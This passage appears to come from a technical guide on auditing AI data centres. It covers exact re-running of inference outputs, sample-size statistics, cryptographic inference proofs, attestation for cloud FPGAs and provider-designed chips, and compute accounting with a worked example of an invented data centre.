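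Rinberg and colleagues propose running the checks on a separate server with its own hardware and software. The main service can then keep its fast, slightly unpredictable software. The checks would also find bugs, so operators would have their own reason to run them. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

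Even 0.5% may be too much for a verifier facing a hostile state. An operator can hide something in whatever tolerance the check allows for rounding differences.

### Matching every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that the verifier does not need to tolerate these differences. The rounding looks random only because the verifier doesn't know the conditions of the original run. Two runs on Nvidia GPUs give identical results, down to the last bit, if the operator records:

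- the chip model
- the exact weights, in the format the operator used
- how it divided the model among chips, for prefill and decode separately
- the versions of all the software, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step.

The first four rarely change while a service is running. Batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one number per step. If the operator mixes prefill and decode in the same step, it must also record each request's phase and length. The verifier doesn't need the text of the other requests in the batch, because that text had no effect on the result in any of Cankaya's experiments.

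The one exception is GPU programs that let parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. Cankaya found such operations only in certain programs for models with compressed integer weights. These operations made one of the tested models, Kimi-K2-Thinking, impossible to reproduce exactly.

Cankaya ran a model ten times on each of seven Nvidia cards: two versions of the A100, two of the H100, and the A40, H200 and L40S. Each card gave identical results every time. The two A100s produced identical results, as did the H100s and the H200, but results differed between chip generations.

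Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts how a GPU will round, so a verifier would not need the same GPU. For one of the two main parts of a model layer, it matched the A100, H100, L40 and L40S bit for bit. It also reproduced the A100's complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights. It could not match the H100 on some very short inputs, for which Nvidia's software used a proprietary method. Cankaya reports no runs on the newer Blackwell chips, AMD GPUs or Google's TPUs.

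Rounding errors can therefore serve as evidence about the hardware and software that produced an output. If an operator declares a batch of 32 requests but secretly adds eight of its own, the larger batch can change the order of addition, and the recorded values then won't match a re-run with 32. For this comparison, the operator can keep a hash of one set of values near the end of the computation instead of every intermediate value, since almost any earlier change would alter the hash.

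This evidence has gaps. Neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results in decode, and batch size had no effect on prefill for sequences longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some newer software, such as DeepSeek's, makes results independent of batch size. That makes replies easier to reproduce but removes the trace of the eight extra requests, so Cankaya suggests that a regulator could require software that preserves it. An auditor also can't use rounding to tell an H100 from an H200, or one H100 from another, so it can't replace a chip's signed identity.

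The verifier needs the type of chip that produced the output, or a program that imitates it. When Cankaya re-ran A100 work on an H100, changing the format of the compressed weights produced a difference 27 times as large as the normal difference between the chips. The effect of changing the batch size could not be distinguished from that normal difference. For an exact check of decode, the verifier also has to repeat the decode steps, because prefill rounds differently. This loses some of the savings from processing the whole reply at once.

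### How many outputs to check

The calculation is the same as for inspecting a sample of GPUs. If a share p of the outputs is misreported and the verifier checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 1% misreported, 459 checks give a chance of 1 − 0.99^459, or just over 99%.

| Share of outputs misreported | Random checks for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
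| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of outputs, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. The same 459 checks work for a service with a million requests a day or a billion, so re-running a sample takes little compute even for a large service. With 6,000 tokens per request and a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, 459 checks take about 5.5 × 10^17 operations. One H100 running at 40% of 10^15 operations a second would finish them in roughly 23 minutes, if the verifier can process whole replies at once.

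Sampling is better at finding widespread cheating than rare events. If one reply in 10 million helped someone plan an attack, a random check of 459 replies would have a 0.005% chance of including it.

The calculation also assumes that each check gives a clear answer. An exact comparison does, but Token-DiFR needs hundreds or thousands of tokens to give one, and it works best when the same fault affects all of them. If 1% of replies came from the wrong model, averaging over many replies would dilute the evidence.

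False records may also occur in clusters. Cankaya calculates that checking 50 batches of 64 requests each (3,200 requests) gives a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1% of requests. This is correct if the false records are scattered. If the operator instead falsifies whole batches, the verifier has made only 50 independent checks, and its chance falls to about 5%. Taking one request from each of 3,200 batches would work better, although the verifier may then need the sizes of all 3,200 batches to re-run the requests exactly.

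The verifier should usually pick requests in proportion to the computation they used. Suppose 1,000 requests out of a million are so long that they take half the chip time. If every request is equally likely to be picked, a sample of 459 has only a 37% chance of including any of the long ones. If the verifier instead picks tokens at random and checks the requests they belong to, about half its checks will be of long requests.

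The operator must not be able to predict or influence the sample. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) examines a design that derives the sample from the operator's commitment. On a small model, an operator could prepare a new commitment in 12.5 milliseconds and keep trying until the sample missed the false part. The paper recommends that the verifier accept only one commitment per request and supply the random number only after receiving it.

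### Cryptographic proofs

The operator could instead prove mathematically that a reply came from a particular model, so the verifier doesn't have to run the model. The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each reply, it then expresses the computation as a very large set of equations and produces a proof, a file that will almost certainly fail the verifier's check if the equations don't hold. The verifier doesn't need the weights or a trusted chip.

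Producing the proof takes far more work than producing the reply. In September 2026 Lim and Yong reported a run with Llama-2-70B, which has 70 billion weights. One inference, limited to eight tokens, took 13.9 hours, and verification took 46 seconds. Running the model in whole-number arithmetic on an ordinary processor took 13.5 hours of that, while committing to the intermediate results and making the proof took 21 minutes.

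Even then, the proof covered only part of the computation. Lim and Yong divided it into 163 chunks and proved five: the first, the last and three chosen at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 chunks was false, the chance of selecting it was 3 in 161, or about 1.9%. A 95% chance of finding the same fault would require 160 independent audits.

Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. Researchers at Anthropic built FlashProve with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a possible tool for checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves every token of a reply.

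| | Lim and Yong | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-70B | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Longest text | 8 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed | 13.9 hours per inference | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU |
| Time to verify | 46 seconds | 17 seconds | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
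| What a proof covers | 5 of 163 chunks | One token by default, or a looser check of every token | The whole reply |
| Hides the weights | No guarantee | Yes | No |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) is the source for FlashProve's speed and verification figures, and gives its overhead as 72 to 94 times the GPU time of normal serving. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable. Progress has been rapid. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model as FlashProve. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured an overhead of 249 to 341 times for zkLLM, another older system, on a model with 7 billion weights.

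Proving every reply would still take too much computation for most services, but they could prove a sample. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could produce 459 proofs of 1,024 tokens each in about 71 minutes. The operator would have to store the requests until the verifier chose the sample.

A larger problem is that all three systems prove replies from a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token at 86.3% of positions. An honest operator that serves the floating-point version may therefore be unable to prove its replies. It would have to serve the whole-number version, and customers might notice the difference.

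*FlashProve-Next*, a separate project, tries to avoid this by proving random parts of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. Under its default settings, an operator could skip just under half the computation for every reply and still pass. Reducing that allowance to 10% makes the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. So far, its published full proofs are for small models.

### Access to weights and prompts

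An outside auditor's main obstacle to re-running outputs is getting the weights. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic treat theirs as among their most valuable secrets, and an auditor who holds a copy becomes another target for thieves.

The operator could keep the weights in its own building and let the auditor control the machine that does the checking. Jin and colleagues designed such a system. The operator commits to the values that pass between groups of layers, the customer chooses which groups to check, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) at the operator's site recomputes those groups and compares the values, allowing for rounding. Only the result of the check leaves the TEE. The TEE handles a few layers at a time, so it doesn't need enough memory for the whole model. The customer does have to trust the TEE.

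Re-running a request also exposes the user's prompt to whoever does the checking. A sample of 459 requests exposes far fewer conversations than a full log would, but some may be medical or legal. Automated checks in a TEE could keep the text from the auditor's staff. A cryptographic proof that hides the weights may still expose the text, as FlashProve's verifier needs the prompt and reply. If a customer has zero retention, the operator must re-run any sampled requests before deleting them.

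*IMMACULATE* (2026) avoids using other people's prompts. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, sends random questions, and reveals its identity only after receiving the replies. The operator must then prove that it computed the replies correctly, so it has to save about 1 KB of data per token in case a customer turns out to be an auditor. As with using a test account to check an operator's logs, the operator must not recognise the auditor, and the method cannot check in-house work.

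The most practical early use of re-running outputs may be to confirm that a company is serving the same model version that outside evaluators tested. *AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's report on a verification workshop, describes this as technically feasible and commercially useful.

### Work that is missing from the records

Like checking certificates for outputs, re-running a sample can't detect work that the operator leaves out of its records. If the operator submits records for 6,000 chips that serve customers but not for 4,000 that train a secret model, all 459 checks will match. To detect the undeclared chips, the verifier has to compare the declared work with the chip time available.

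A correct output also doesn't show which building it was computed in. The operator could generate the replies on chips elsewhere and attribute them to the audited hall, freeing the chips there for something else. Checking the exact rounding in the outputs would reveal the use of a different generation of chip, but not the use of an H100 in another building.

A valid proof also does not establish how much work the operator did. Lim and Yong cite research on models whose secret weights allow them to run with much less computation than their published size suggests. An auditor who estimates chip time from that size would overestimate the work the operator's chips did. Using a well-known open model reduces this risk. For a secret model, the auditor would need to inspect the weights or measure how long the declared work takes on a chip the auditor controls.

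## Audit FPGAs and chips designed by the cloud provider

Researchers developed most of the methods described so far on Nvidia GPUs. Cloud companies also rent out FPGAs, whose circuits the tenant chooses, and chips of their own design, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia. An FPGA is difficult to audit because its circuits can change within seconds. For chips designed by the provider, it is hard to find anyone except the provider who can vouch for them.

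### How a tenant uses a cloud FPGA

An FPGA consists mostly of small lookup tables and the switches that connect them. Each table stores an output for every combination of its inputs, so a table with two inputs holds four bits. If the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, the table acts as an AND gate, and changing two of the bits turns it into an OR gate. The bitstream is the file that fills in the tables and sets the switches. According to the survey *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (Jin, Gohil and colleagues, 2020), each FPGA that Amazon then offered had more than two million programmable cells.

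A cloud tenant does not control the whole chip. AWS divides each FPGA in its current F2 machines into two regions, one for its own circuits, called the Shell, and one for the tenant's design. The Shell leaves 88% of the chip's resources to the tenant. The Shell includes the connection to the server, so everything that passes between the server's processor and the tenant's design goes through AWS's circuits.

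The Shell also contains a management channel, which AWS keeps open as long as the tenant has the machine, even while the tenant changes the design. The Shell cuts off requests that take too long, and resets the fast memory if a design tries to use an address that doesn't exist. If a design draws too much power, the system stops the design's clocks, according to AWS's *Amazon FPGA Image (AFI) Management Tools*. These controls protect the hardware and work the same way whether the design encodes video or runs a language model.

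Switching between those two jobs takes seconds. In *ShEF*, a proposal for securing cloud FPGAs, Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis (2021) measured about 6.2 seconds to load a design on AWS's earlier F1 machines. The command that clears an FPGA also clears its memory, so an inspector who arrives afterwards can't tell from the chip what it was doing before. A list of 800 FPGAs is therefore even weaker evidence of use than a list of 800 GPUs. It is also harder to convert into TPP, because an FPGA's arithmetic speed depends on the circuit it holds.

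### How AWS registers a design

A tenant can't load just any file onto an F2 machine. AWS first has to turn the design into a registered image:

1. **Compile.** The developer describes the circuit in code. Software from AMD, which makes the FPGAs, works out which tables and connections to use and produces a design checkpoint, a compiled version of the circuit.
2. **Submit.** The developer uploads the checkpoint with a manifest, a short file that describes it.
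3. **Check.** AWS verifies the checkpoint's hash, the Shell version and the clock settings. It rejects designs that use any of 15 restricted components, or in which logic feeds directly back into itself.
4. **Build.** AWS combines the design with the Shell and generates the bitstream, which can take hours. It encrypts the result and gives nobody a copy, including the developer, according to AWS re:Post's *AWS AFI generated by F1 instance*, an answer on the company's support forum.
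5. **Register.** AWS gives the image one identifier for its region and another that is valid worldwide, as AWS's *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide* explains.
6. **Load.** On the rented machine, the tenant enters the worldwide identifier and the number of the FPGA that should receive the image.

AWS lists no check of what the design is for. The image's record includes the owner's account number, the creation time, the Shell version, a name and a description. The tenant writes the name and description and can change them later, so an image labelled "video encoder" could have a different purpose.

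The owner of an image may also not be its user, because an owner can allow other accounts to load the image or make it public. If the owner copies an image to another region, the copy gets a new regional identifier but keeps the worldwide one, so an auditor should search by the worldwide identifier. The auditor should also ask AWS early on to preserve any image that matters, because it can't be recovered once the owner deletes every copy.

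To keep the platform stable, AWS restricts components such as DNA_PORT, which would let a design read an identifier that the manufacturer set in the chip. A tenant therefore cannot use that identifier to show an auditor which FPGA it rented, and only AWS can link an image to a physical chip.

### What a record of image, machine and time would prove

The most useful record for an auditor would list each image, the FPGA it ran on, and when the tenant loaded and removed it. AWS's tools show which image each FPGA holds now, but the guide to them does not mention a history of past images. Load commands reach AWS through the management channel, so AWS could keep such a history. An auditor should ask whether it does, and how long it retains the records.

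Suppose such a record covers a machine with eight FPGAs over 30 days, or 5,760 FPGA-hours. Image A was loaded for 3,840 of those hours and image B for the other 1,920. The auditor then has to investigate two designs instead of 5,760 hours of computation. If the developer can show that A only encodes video, the auditor can rule out inference for two-thirds of the time. This approach would not work for a GPU, which can run a different program at any moment without changing its circuits.

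If B turns out to be a language-model accelerator, the 1,920 hours are an upper limit on its inference time, because the FPGAs may have been idle for some of them. The record also wouldn't identify the model. Neural-network accelerators usually read the weights from memory, so a tenant can switch models without loading a new image.

The saving depends on tenants using a small number of images for a long time. According to AWS's *create-fpga-image* reference page, one image can be loaded onto many machines. The auditor has to investigate that image only once. But if the developer makes a small change and resubmits the design, AWS registers another image, and the auditor has to establish that it does the same job as the first.

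### Why a design's file does not readily reveal inference

A bitstream is a long string of bits without labels such as "attention layer" or "video frame". Even with an unencrypted copy, an analyst would have to reconstruct the circuit from its tables and switches and then work out its purpose. Different jobs can use similar circuits. Zhao and colleagues tested one design that computes a neural network layer and another that rotates and stretches images, and both depend on multiplying and adding numbers. A search for multiplication circuits would therefore flag a lot of work unrelated to AI.

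AWS has a better starting point because it receives the checkpoint and must generate the bitstream from it. It could compare new checkpoints with those of known inference accelerators. This might find a lightly modified public design but would be much less useful for a privately developed one.

The developer's source code would be the most direct evidence, but the auditor would also need proof that it produced the registered image. When the developer submits the checkpoint, AWS checks its hash. If AWS keeps that hash, the auditor can confirm that the developer has handed over the same checkpoint. Linking the checkpoint to the source code is harder. Imamura's proposal to compile code inside a TEE could in principle do this, but the prototype handled a Python program, not a circuit.

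An auditor could also compare a design's declared purpose with the amount of data passing through the Shell, if AWS were willing to measure it. Uncompressed high-definition video at 60 frames a second, with two bytes per pixel, is about 250 MB a second, while a language model producing 1,000 tokens a second sends out only about 4 KB. The auditor could therefore question a declared video encoder that receives almost no data. Low traffic would not prove that the design runs inference, however, because other workloads also move little data. Zhao and colleagues also tested a Bitcoin-mining design that takes in 76 bytes, computes for a long time and returns four.

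### Attestation for an FPGA

FPGA makers already let customers protect their designs with encryption. *AgEncID* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2023) lists products from Xilinx (now part of AMD), Altera and Microsemi that support it. The customer puts a secret key in the chip before installing it somewhere less secure, and the chip uses the key to decrypt the bitstream.

This arrangement does not suit a cloud, where the tenant never handles the chip. It also can't provide attestation, because the same secret key encrypts and decrypts, so anyone who can check a chip's messages can also forge them. Attestation needs a private key that stays in the chip, like the one in an Nvidia GPU.

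ShEF adds such a key without changing the hardware:

1. The chip maker burns a secret key into each FPGA. It uses that key to encrypt firmware containing a private device key, and publishes the matching public key.
2. When the FPGA starts, it decrypts the firmware. The firmware hashes a small program called the Security Kernel and signs the hash with the device key. It then uses the result to generate an attestation key, which is specific to that chip and that version of the kernel.
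3. The verifier sends a random number. The kernel hashes the encrypted bitstream and signs a report containing the random number, the bitstream's hash and the kernel's own hash.
4. The verifier traces the signatures back to the chip maker's public key, looks up the kernel's hash in a public list, and compares the bitstream's hash with the expected value.
5. If everything matches, the verifier sends the key that decrypts the bitstream. The kernel loads the design, then monitors the chip's programming and debugging ports for tampering.

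In ShEF, the company that developed the design carries out these checks for the tenant whose data the design will process. A tenant that develops its own design carries out the checks itself. Developers and tenants have to trust the chip maker and the software that compiled the design, but not the cloud provider, its Shell or the server's processor.

An outside auditor could use the same report to check a provider's load records. The report shows what the FPGA held at one moment, so the auditor would have to repeat the challenge at unpredictable times, as with a GPU. Because the hash is of an encrypted file, the auditor would also need the decryption key, and probably the source code, from the developer to learn what the circuit does.

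The checks themselves are quick. On a small development board, the whole process from switching on the power to loading the design took 5.1 seconds. ShEF's other component is more expensive. Called the Shield, it encrypts all the data that passes between the tenant's design and the provider's Shell, including data on its way to memory. Zhao and colleagues measured its effect on five designs running on AWS:

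| Design | Running time compared with no Shield |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Almost unchanged |
| One layer of a neural network | 1.20 to 1.35 times |
| Image transformation | 1.41 to 2.22 times |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1.85 to 3.15 times |
| A small complete neural network | 3.20 to 3.83 times, or 2.31 with a faster authentication circuit |

The complete neural network slowed down most because it had to wait while the Shield authenticated large blocks of weights. This slowdown is far greater than the 1% to 3% that Asad and Grunseid measured for inference on well-configured GPUs. However, the Shield is meant to keep data private. An auditor who only wants to know which design an FPGA holds could in principle do without it and accept only the delay of a few seconds at startup.

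Zhao and colleagues did not demonstrate the complete system in a commercial cloud, because AWS did not allow them to install their startup process on its machines. They tested that process on their own board and tested the Shield on AWS, where they assumed that the startup checks had succeeded.

### Later designs

*T-Edge* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) puts the security controller in a protected part of an ordinary processor that shares a chip with the FPGA, so there is no external cable between the controller and the FPGA for an attacker to tap. A provisioning service burns a private key into each chip and publishes the matching public key alongside the chip's serial number. At startup, the chip signs a report containing its identity and a hash of the application.

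That report would identify both the chip and the software to an auditor in one signed statement. Shen and colleagues checked the protocol with an automated proof tool and built a prototype on a development board. Their design would not transfer directly to AWS's F2 machines, where the main processor and the FPGAs are separate chips.

Debnath and colleagues worked on managing keys for many FPGAs. In their scheme, AgEncID, a developer encrypts a design once for a group of FPGAs, and each FPGA decrypts it with its own private key. *Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that also authenticates each FPGA and ties the bitstream to that FPGA's identity.

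Authentication takes about 4.35 milliseconds, so checking 10,000 FPGAs one after another would take about 44 seconds. Adding an FPGA to a group takes about 5 microseconds. The full decryption process, running in software on a development board, took 191 milliseconds. Slow cryptography is therefore unlikely to be what prevents cloud companies from offering FPGA attestation.

A bigger obstacle is that AWS needs to read a developer's design to check for circuits that might damage its hardware. In this scheme, the cloud provider passes on messages but holds none of the keys, so it can't read the design. Confidential computing on GPUs involves a similar conflict. On FPGAs, AWS could perhaps keep checking and building the image, while the chip signs a statement of which image it loaded. The auditor would still have to trust AWS about how it built the image, but not about where and when the image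 ran.

### What the clouds offer now

AWS signs its images, and the Shell helps validate each image's signature as the image loads. This helps stop the wrong image from loading, but it is AWS's own check. For independent evidence, an auditor would need a fresh report signed by the FPGA itself, and should ask AWS whether an F2 machine can produce one.

Microsoft's *FPGA attestation for Azure NP-Series VMs (Preview)* describes a service that validates a customer's design and returns a bitstream that the customer can load. An "attested" design on Azure has passed checks similar to those AWS makes when it registers an image. Attestation here does not mean that a chip signed a statement about what it loaded, so an auditor should not accept it as proof that the design ran on a particular FPGA.

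Commercial clouds usually give each FPGA to one tenant at a time, so an auditor with accurate allocation records can attribute a chip's activity at any given time to a single customer.

### Microsoft's own inference, and what runs on FPGAs today

Microsoft was an early large-scale user of FPGAs for its own inference. Jin and colleagues' survey reports that FPGAs increased the throughput of Microsoft's Bing search engine by 50% and reduced delays by 25%. Microsoft's Brainwave project developed a neural-network processor that engineers could load onto an FPGA and that ran at 10 to more than 35 trillion operations a second. The top figure is roughly a twenty-eighth of the H100's 16-bit speed, though the two speeds may be for different number formats.

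Microsoft also used FPGAs for networking, so an auditor who counted the FPGAs in its data centres would not have learned how many were running neural networks. Microsoft owned the chips, developed the designs and was its own customer, so the auditor would have had to rely on Microsoft's records.

Azure's first FPGA service for outside customers was easier to classify because, as of 2020, it supported only machine learning. The later NP machines let tenants load their own designs. Microsoft lists machine-learning inference, video transcoding and database search among their uses. It stopped selling new reservations for them on 2 April 2026 and will shut them down on 31 May 2027.

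AWS still offers FPGAs, but promotes them mainly for work other than AI inference. It advertises 95 times faster analysis of graph databases and 10 times faster genomics than on ordinary processors. A post on the AWS high-performance computing blog describes moving an emulator from the older F1 machines. These are the uses AWS chooses to advertise, so an auditor would need the load records to find out how many hours tenants spend on each.

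F2 machines could run small language models. Each FPGA reads its fast memory at up to 460 GiB (about 494 billion bytes) a second. If 8 billion one-byte weights fit in that memory, the FPGA could read them in about 16 milliseconds and produce at most about 60 tokens a second for one user. The eight FPGAs in the largest machine can together read nearly 4 trillion bytes a second, slightly more than an H100, though a model split among them would lose time to communication. An auditor with limited time should probably check the GPUs first, but shouldn't exclude FPGAs from an inference audit just because the operator bought them for genomics.

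### Chips designed by Google and Amazon

When a tenant rents an Nvidia GPU from AWS, Nvidia has a record of selling the chip, AWS has a record of where it is installed, and the tenant has a record of when it was used. When Google runs Gemini on TPUs in its own data centre, Google is the designer, owner, operator and user. An auditor then has no independent designer's sales records to compare with the operator's inventory, and there may be no tenant to dispute the hours of use that the operator reports.

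Even if Google installed a cryptographic key in each TPU, signed the certificates and published the reference values for the firmware, a valid report would prove only that someone with a Google-certified key had signed it. Trail of Bits raised the same problem with Apple's use of its own chips for Private Cloud Compute. The signature would help a Google Cloud tenant who trusts Google to detect a faulty or altered machine, but it would be much less useful to a regulator auditing Google.

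An auditor should ask Google about each type of TPU, and AWS about Trainium and Inferentia:

- Which counters does the chip have, who can read them, and does the hardware sign the readings?
- Does each chip have its own private key, who certifies it, and can an outsider send it a challenge?
- Does a signed report cover only the firmware, or also the tenant's software and the model's weights?

Answers about an Nvidia GPU or one of AWS's FPGAs do not apply to these chips. Until the provider confirms whether a chip has a feature, the auditor should record that feature as unknown rather than absent. The names Trainium and Inferentia, and Google's labels for its training and inference TPUs, are not evidence of how a chip is being used.

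Google's TPU 8tx could provide some independent evidence, because AMD could vouch for its own processor and the protected virtual machine running on it. AMD's signature alone would not establish anything about the TPU, so an auditor needs to find out which company signed each part of a report.

The auditor would also have to adapt the telemetry and power methods. Kimpson's method, which flags whatever differs from the declared work, may be the easiest to transfer, but the verifier would have to make new reference recordings on TPUs or Trainium chips and measure the false-alarm rate.

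To re-run outputs and compare them exactly, the verifier might have to rent a TPU from Google, the company under audit. A comparison that tolerates rounding differences could use other hardware, but the verifier would first have to measure how much TPU and GPU results differ when both run the same computation correctly.

Some evidence can still come from outside the provider. Google and Amazon rely on other companies to manufacture their chips, so an auditor could compare the manufacturers' delivery records with the provider's inventory. Outside customers can confirm the hours they rented.

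Export rules are less helpful for a cloud provider's own chips than for GPUs. A company that ships its own chips to its own data centre abroad both makes and answers the customer inquiry that the US remote-access rule requires. A regulator would therefore have more reason to inspect the site or interview the manufacturer than to rely on the paperwork.

### How the types of chip compare

The table covers Nvidia's data centre GPUs, the FPGAs that AWS offers, and the chips that Google and Amazon design. "Unknown" means an auditor has to ask the provider.

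| | Nvidia GPUs | Cloud FPGAs | TPUs, Trainium and Inferentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The chip signs a fresh challenge with a key that Nvidia certifies | ShEF and T-Edge add a device key; unknown whether an outsider can challenge an F2 chip | Unknown; any key that the provider certifies would need outside support |
| Telemetry | Nine standard counters can separate undisguised training from inference if the readings are genuine | AWS can see the current image, some errors and excessive power use, which do not identify inference | Unknown which counters outsiders can read and whether the hardware signs them |
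| Software attestation | Covers firmware; a tenant's software also needs a TEE, and the model needs a hash of its weights | ShEF signs a hash of the loaded design, but not of the model's weights; unknown whether F2 offers a signed report | Google has announced confidential computing for the TPU 8tx, with important details unpublished when TechRadar checked; unknown for Trainium and Inferentia |
| Published evidence | Tests on real GPUs, including Gu and colleagues' reconstruction of H100 attestation | Prototypes on development boards; Zhao and colleagues tested the Shield on AWS, but not secure startup | The main studies of telemetry, current probes and exact re-runs used Nvidia GPUs, so their accuracy on these chips is unknown |

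## Put the evidence together in one audit

No single method covers everything a data centre's chips do, so an auditor has to combine several kinds of evidence. Compute accounting is a way to do this. The auditor adds up all the hours the chips could have worked, subtracts the hours that other evidence has verified, and asks whether the remainder is large enough to hold a violation. Scher and Thiergart describe this argument in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Baker and colleagues worked out several ways to do the sum:

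unexplained chip-hours = (number of chips × hours) − verified chip-hours.

### A month in an invented data centre

This example uses an invented data centre, with invented figures for its customers and the speed of its services. It has 10,000 H100s, and the audit covers 30 days (720 hours), which gives 7.2 million chip-hours. If every chip ran at 40% of 10^15 operations a second all month, the fleet would perform about 1.0 × 10^25 operations.

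| Use | Chip-hours | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own API service, running a model with 70 billion weights | 4,000,000 | Token counts and a re-run sample of outputs |
| Tenants that share attestation reports | 2,120,000 | Signed reports, requested at random times |
| A tenant's customer-service chatbot, on bare machines | 360,000 | The tenant's token counts |
| Chips switched off or under repair | 360,000 | Inspections and power meters |
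| Unexplained | 360,000 | None |

The chatbot's owner rented 1,000 chips for the whole month, or 720,000 chip-hours. The chatbot's token counts account for only half of those chip-hours, and the other 360,000 are the unexplained 5%.

At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in those 360,000 chip-hours. That is a twentieth of the EU's training threshold of 10^25, so the unexplained hours were too few for a training run of that size. But a run can last longer than a month, and if the same 5% went unexplained every month, the total would reach the threshold after about 19 months. The auditor should therefore carry the unexplained hours forward from one audit to the next. The auditor should also allow for hidden work that runs more efficiently than usual, because at 90% utilisation the chips could perform 1.2 × 10^24 operations in the same hours.

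The US remote-access rule depends on how many chips a customer has at one time, so the auditor would use the allocation records instead.

### Convert tokens to chip-hours

The largest line in the table depends on a conversion. The operator declares that its API service processed 14.4 trillion tokens, counting prompts and replies together, and the auditor has to work out how many chip-hours that would take. Baker and colleagues give the formula

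chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that the work achieves.

Each token takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations, so the declared work comes to 2.0 × 10^24 operations. An H100's peak is about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. If the auditor runs the same service on a test chip and measures 1,000 tokens a second, utilisation is 14%. The formula then gives 4.0 million chip-hours, the same number the operator assigned to the service.

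The result is very sensitive to the measured speed. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. The next table changes only the assumed speed of the API service:

| Assumed speed per chip | Chip-hours the tokens account for | Unexplained share of the fleet | Operations the remainder could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
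| 1,000 tokens a second | 4.0 million | 5% | 5 × 10^23 |
| 1,200 tokens a second | 3.3 million | 14% | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 2,857 tokens a second (40% utilisation) | 1.4 million | 41% | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| 7,143 tokens a second (the chip's peak) | 0.56 million | 53% | 5.5 × 10^24 |

Overestimating the speed by 20% nearly triples the unexplained share. If the auditor cautiously assumes the chip's peak speed, an honest operator can't account for half its fleet. An underestimate is easier to notice. At 800 tokens a second, the declared work would need 5 million chip-hours, a million more than the service had, so either the speed estimate is too low or the operator has overstated its tokens.

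Baker and colleagues recommend estimating the best speed that operators achieve in practice, rather than a theoretical maximum, and offering technical help to operators that fall short of it. For inference, the auditor should also do the calculation for each hour. A chatbot has fewer users at night, so its chips should be idle some of the time, but a monthly average does not show whether they were idle or doing other work.

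The same authors describe two other ways to do the accounting. The first uses power and other physical measurements to estimate how many operations the chips performed, then compares the estimate with the declared work. The second counts only the chip-hours in which the power pattern matches a declared job. This method would complement the token calculation well, because an operator that made its service run much faster would probably change the power pattern too.

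Training creates a further difficulty because developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 10^25 operations in theory but uses 1.5 × 10^25 on the chips. An operator that falsely claims to have done this recalculation could use the extra 0.5 × 10^25 operations for something else. Inference does not normally involve this recalculation.

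Some evidence doesn't require the conversion. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, and limiting the network connections between groups so that they can exchange text but not the much larger volumes of data that training needs. One group of 128 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^23 operations in the month at 40% utilisation. If the limits held, no training run in the unexplained hours could exceed that. The limits could interfere with legitimate video services, and better methods of training over slow connections would make them less effective.

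### Why harmful inference is harder to rule out

A remainder too small for a large training run can still serve many people. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, the 360,000 unexplained chip-hours could process 1.3 trillion tokens, or 1.3 billion requests if each prompt and its reply total 1,000 tokens.

Suppose a rule forbids using a model to help plan attacks, and the auditor wants to rule out even 1,000 such requests. One H100 could answer them in about 17 minutes, which is one part in 26 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours the auditor would have to account for. No method in this audit comes close to that precision.

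Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They expect small deployments to fit within the margin of error of power meters and other sensors. They think on-chip security features, or devices that intercept network traffic, might eventually detect these deployments.

The hours that the auditor has verified can also include harmful requests. Compute accounting might establish that the API service processed 14.4 trillion tokens, but not that every request was lawful. To check that, someone has to examine the content or rely on automated filters.

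The method is more useful for rules about the scale of deployment. If a regulator banned a company from offering a model to the public, serving that model to tens of millions of people would need enough chips to leave a noticeable gap in the accounts. For stricter control of inference, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that building closely.

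### Six layers of verification

Compute accounting is a check for undeclared work on known chips. The auditor must also check that the declared work took place, that it complied with the rules, and that the operator has no undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues point out that someone planning a violation will target the weakest of these checks. They also suggest setting a stricter threshold for each check than for the audit as a whole, because small violations can add up across checks.

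They propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all of these checks:

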